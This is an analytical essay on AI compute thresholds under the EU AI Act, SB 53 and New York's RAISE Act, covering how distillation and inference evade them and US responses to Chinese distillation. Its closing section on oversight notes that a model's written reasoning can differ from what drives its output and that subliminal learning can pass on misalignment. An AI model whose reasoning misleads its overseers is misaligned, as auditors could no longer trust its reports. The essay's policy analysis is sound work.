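The EU threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5–15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to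 one. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also let more models like R1 fall below it.

### What counts in the European Union

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count the compute:

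| Compute used for | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Rollouts should count too, because the guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, though they don't mention rollouts by name. Inference during training mostly counts, as Ord assumed. Compute used to answer users doesn't count, because the Act refers to work that improves a model before deployment.

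A distilled model can fall far below the threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a student with 10¹⁰ parameters on 10¹³ tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating 800,000 traces with the example teacher and training the student on them adds less than 1%. The total is about a seventeenth of the threshold. The teacher's training would not count, even if it had taken 10²⁶ FLOP.

The guidelines may close part of this gap for a company that distils its own models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another. A provider may therefore have the same duties for a small model as for the large one it was derived from. This approach would not cover a competitor that trained a student model on answers bought from another company's model. The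 competitor should still count the compute used to generate that private data, but can't calculate it without knowing the teacher model's size.

Ord wrote that the threshold requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. The guidelines go further in one respect, because they require a provider to estimate its total compute before its large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, so a long programme of reinforcement learning could trigger a later notification.

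This early warning helps little if a company never intends to sell the model in the EU. The Act's definition also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act does cover AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. But he finds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties for such systems would apply to inference.

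### Inference in safety evaluations

Once a model counts as a systemic risk, inference at deployment does matter. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for risk assessments to consider the computing resources available at inference, as far as the provider can foresee them. An appendix requires evaluators to make a serious effort to bring out a model's full abilities, and to match the resources of people who might misuse it.

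Changing test-time compute is one way to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities during evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute found reports of flexible token limits in companies' cybersecurity tests, and of five attempts per question in tests on chemical and biological weapons. A determined attacker might make far more than five attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% with five attempts and 99.3% with 500.

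A model below the threshold is exempt from these evaluations unless the Commission designates it on the basis of its abilities or impact. The Commission could in principle have designated R1, but someone would first have had to test the model with a large inference budget to discover that it deserved designation. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, and that the criteria for systemic risk had a lower priority.

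### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training and a test of the company's revenue. A model that reaches the same ability through inference at deployment stays below the training threshold, and Ord notes that regulators could not switch to a capability threshold under this law. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted by Counsel Stack, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it can include harm from a model that is still inside the laboratory.

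New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may treat distillation more strictly than the EU does. The National Law Review describes it as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as smaller models trained on a larger model's output. Coverage would then depend on where a model's abilities came from as well as on its own compute. The act would still apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which leaves out many that might copy larger models this way.

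That description predates the final amendment. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, and it narrowed the definition of covered developers. The earlier description is therefore weak evidence that the distillation clause survived.

Congress may replace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's sponsor lists both laws among the state laws it would override, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The post warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state rules could remain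 in force.

### Three ways to change the rules

Regulators could base the threshold on capability, and Ord suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget. This addresses the risk directly, and EU law already permits it. But evaluations are expensive, and their results depend on the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. A company also can't test a model before training it, though it can estimate the training compute in advance. Ansari therefore favours keeping compute thresholds as a first screen for models that need closer attention. That works only if the threshold is low enough to catch models like R1.

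Ord also considered a second, lower compute threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models specially trained in long reasoning. R1 would have exceeded it. But this would make the rule more complicated, and the training condition would exclude few leading models, since nearly all of them now reason at length.

Entity-based rules apply to a company instead of a model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed them in a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Ord thinks the secrecy of inference during training strengthens the case for them. A regulator could ask a large developer about all its work, including models it uses only internally, without deciding where one model ends and the next begins. But a small company can distil a capable model or download an open one, and a rule for large companies would miss it. Lowering the size limit would bring in many harmless firms.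 Such rules therefore address secret progress at the largest laboratories better than they address the spread of capabilities.

The third option is to regulate inference itself. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. These measures need no research breakthrough, and the EU could add them to the Code of Practice. But a limit on each call doesn't cap the total reasoning an agent does. An agent that makes 300 calls of 30,000 tokens uses 9 million tokens without exceeding a limit of 30,000 per call, and a user can also run many attempts in parallel. Tests would have to cover the budget for a whole task.

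The poster exaggerates in suggesting that inference for an agent's task can far exceed the model's training compute. Those 9 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the example model, and it would take over three million such tasks to match its pre-training compute. The total across all users can exceed it, but a regulator can infer little from this about how dangerous any one task is.

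Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. He found that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, though it may not work well enough for regulation. He found none adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model, and people who run open models on their own hardware can avoid a provider's checks. Ansari made the ratings himself, and a second rater checked seven of them, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step less ready.

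Ord made a more basic objection in his February paper: compute thresholds separate potentially dangerous models from harmless ones, whereas a limit on inference regulates how people use a model, which is harder. One reply is that cloud companies already know who rents their chips and could check and record their largest customers. Doing this for ordinary requests would be much more intrusive, because training involves a few long jobs while inference involves enormous numbers of short requests that may contain private information. Inference rules therefore seem most workable for unusually large budgets on commercial services and least workable for open models.

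### US government action on distillation

Distillation is not illegal, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. In July 2026, US officials told Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments. That month Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened to respond to "covert, industrial-scale" distillation with sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

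In September, the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended ways to detect and prevent it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over the allegations or adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation. Diplomacy may have contributed to this restraint. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) had reported in June that the White House decided against listing DeepSeek on grounds other than distillation because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with China.

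November's rule on renting chips affects distillation only indirectly. A Chinese company that buys answers from an American model uses the American company's chips, so the rule doesn't limit the number of answers it can collect. The rule may limit the Chinese company's ability to train a student model on those answers and to run the reinforcement learning that usually follows. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the rule should affect a large reinforcement learning programme much more than a small distillation project.

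### Oversight through visible reasoning

More inference at deployment can make a model easier to oversee, because a reviewer has more chances to notice a harmful plan in a long trace than in a short answer. But a company that hides its traces to prevent distillation also hides them from honest reviewers.

Caparelli Piochi's proposal would reduce this conflict, since providers would store the full traces and show them to auditors on request, but not to customers. It would need strong security, because a store of complete traces would be valuable to anyone who wanted to copy the model. The traces must also reflect how the model reaches its answers. Caparelli Piochi notes that experiments have found differences between a model's written reasoning and the factors that determined its output, and that rewarding the reasoning steps during training can make them less faithful.

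Using inference during training could leave auditors with less written reasoning to read. In Ord's version of iterated distillation, each successor model answers without its teacher's long reasoning. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network can choose a move without any record of the alternatives that earlier searches examined. If language models were developed this way, auditors would need the teachers' reasoning traces from training, and even those would not show how the successor reaches a new answer.

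So far, training has mostly had the opposite effect. Both R1-Zero and R1's students learned to write longer traces, which are not always easier to check. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, but this kind of reward makes a trace more readable, not necessarily more faithful. Reviewing the training traces also has limits, because subliminal learning can pass on a teacher's misalignment through solutions that look harmless.
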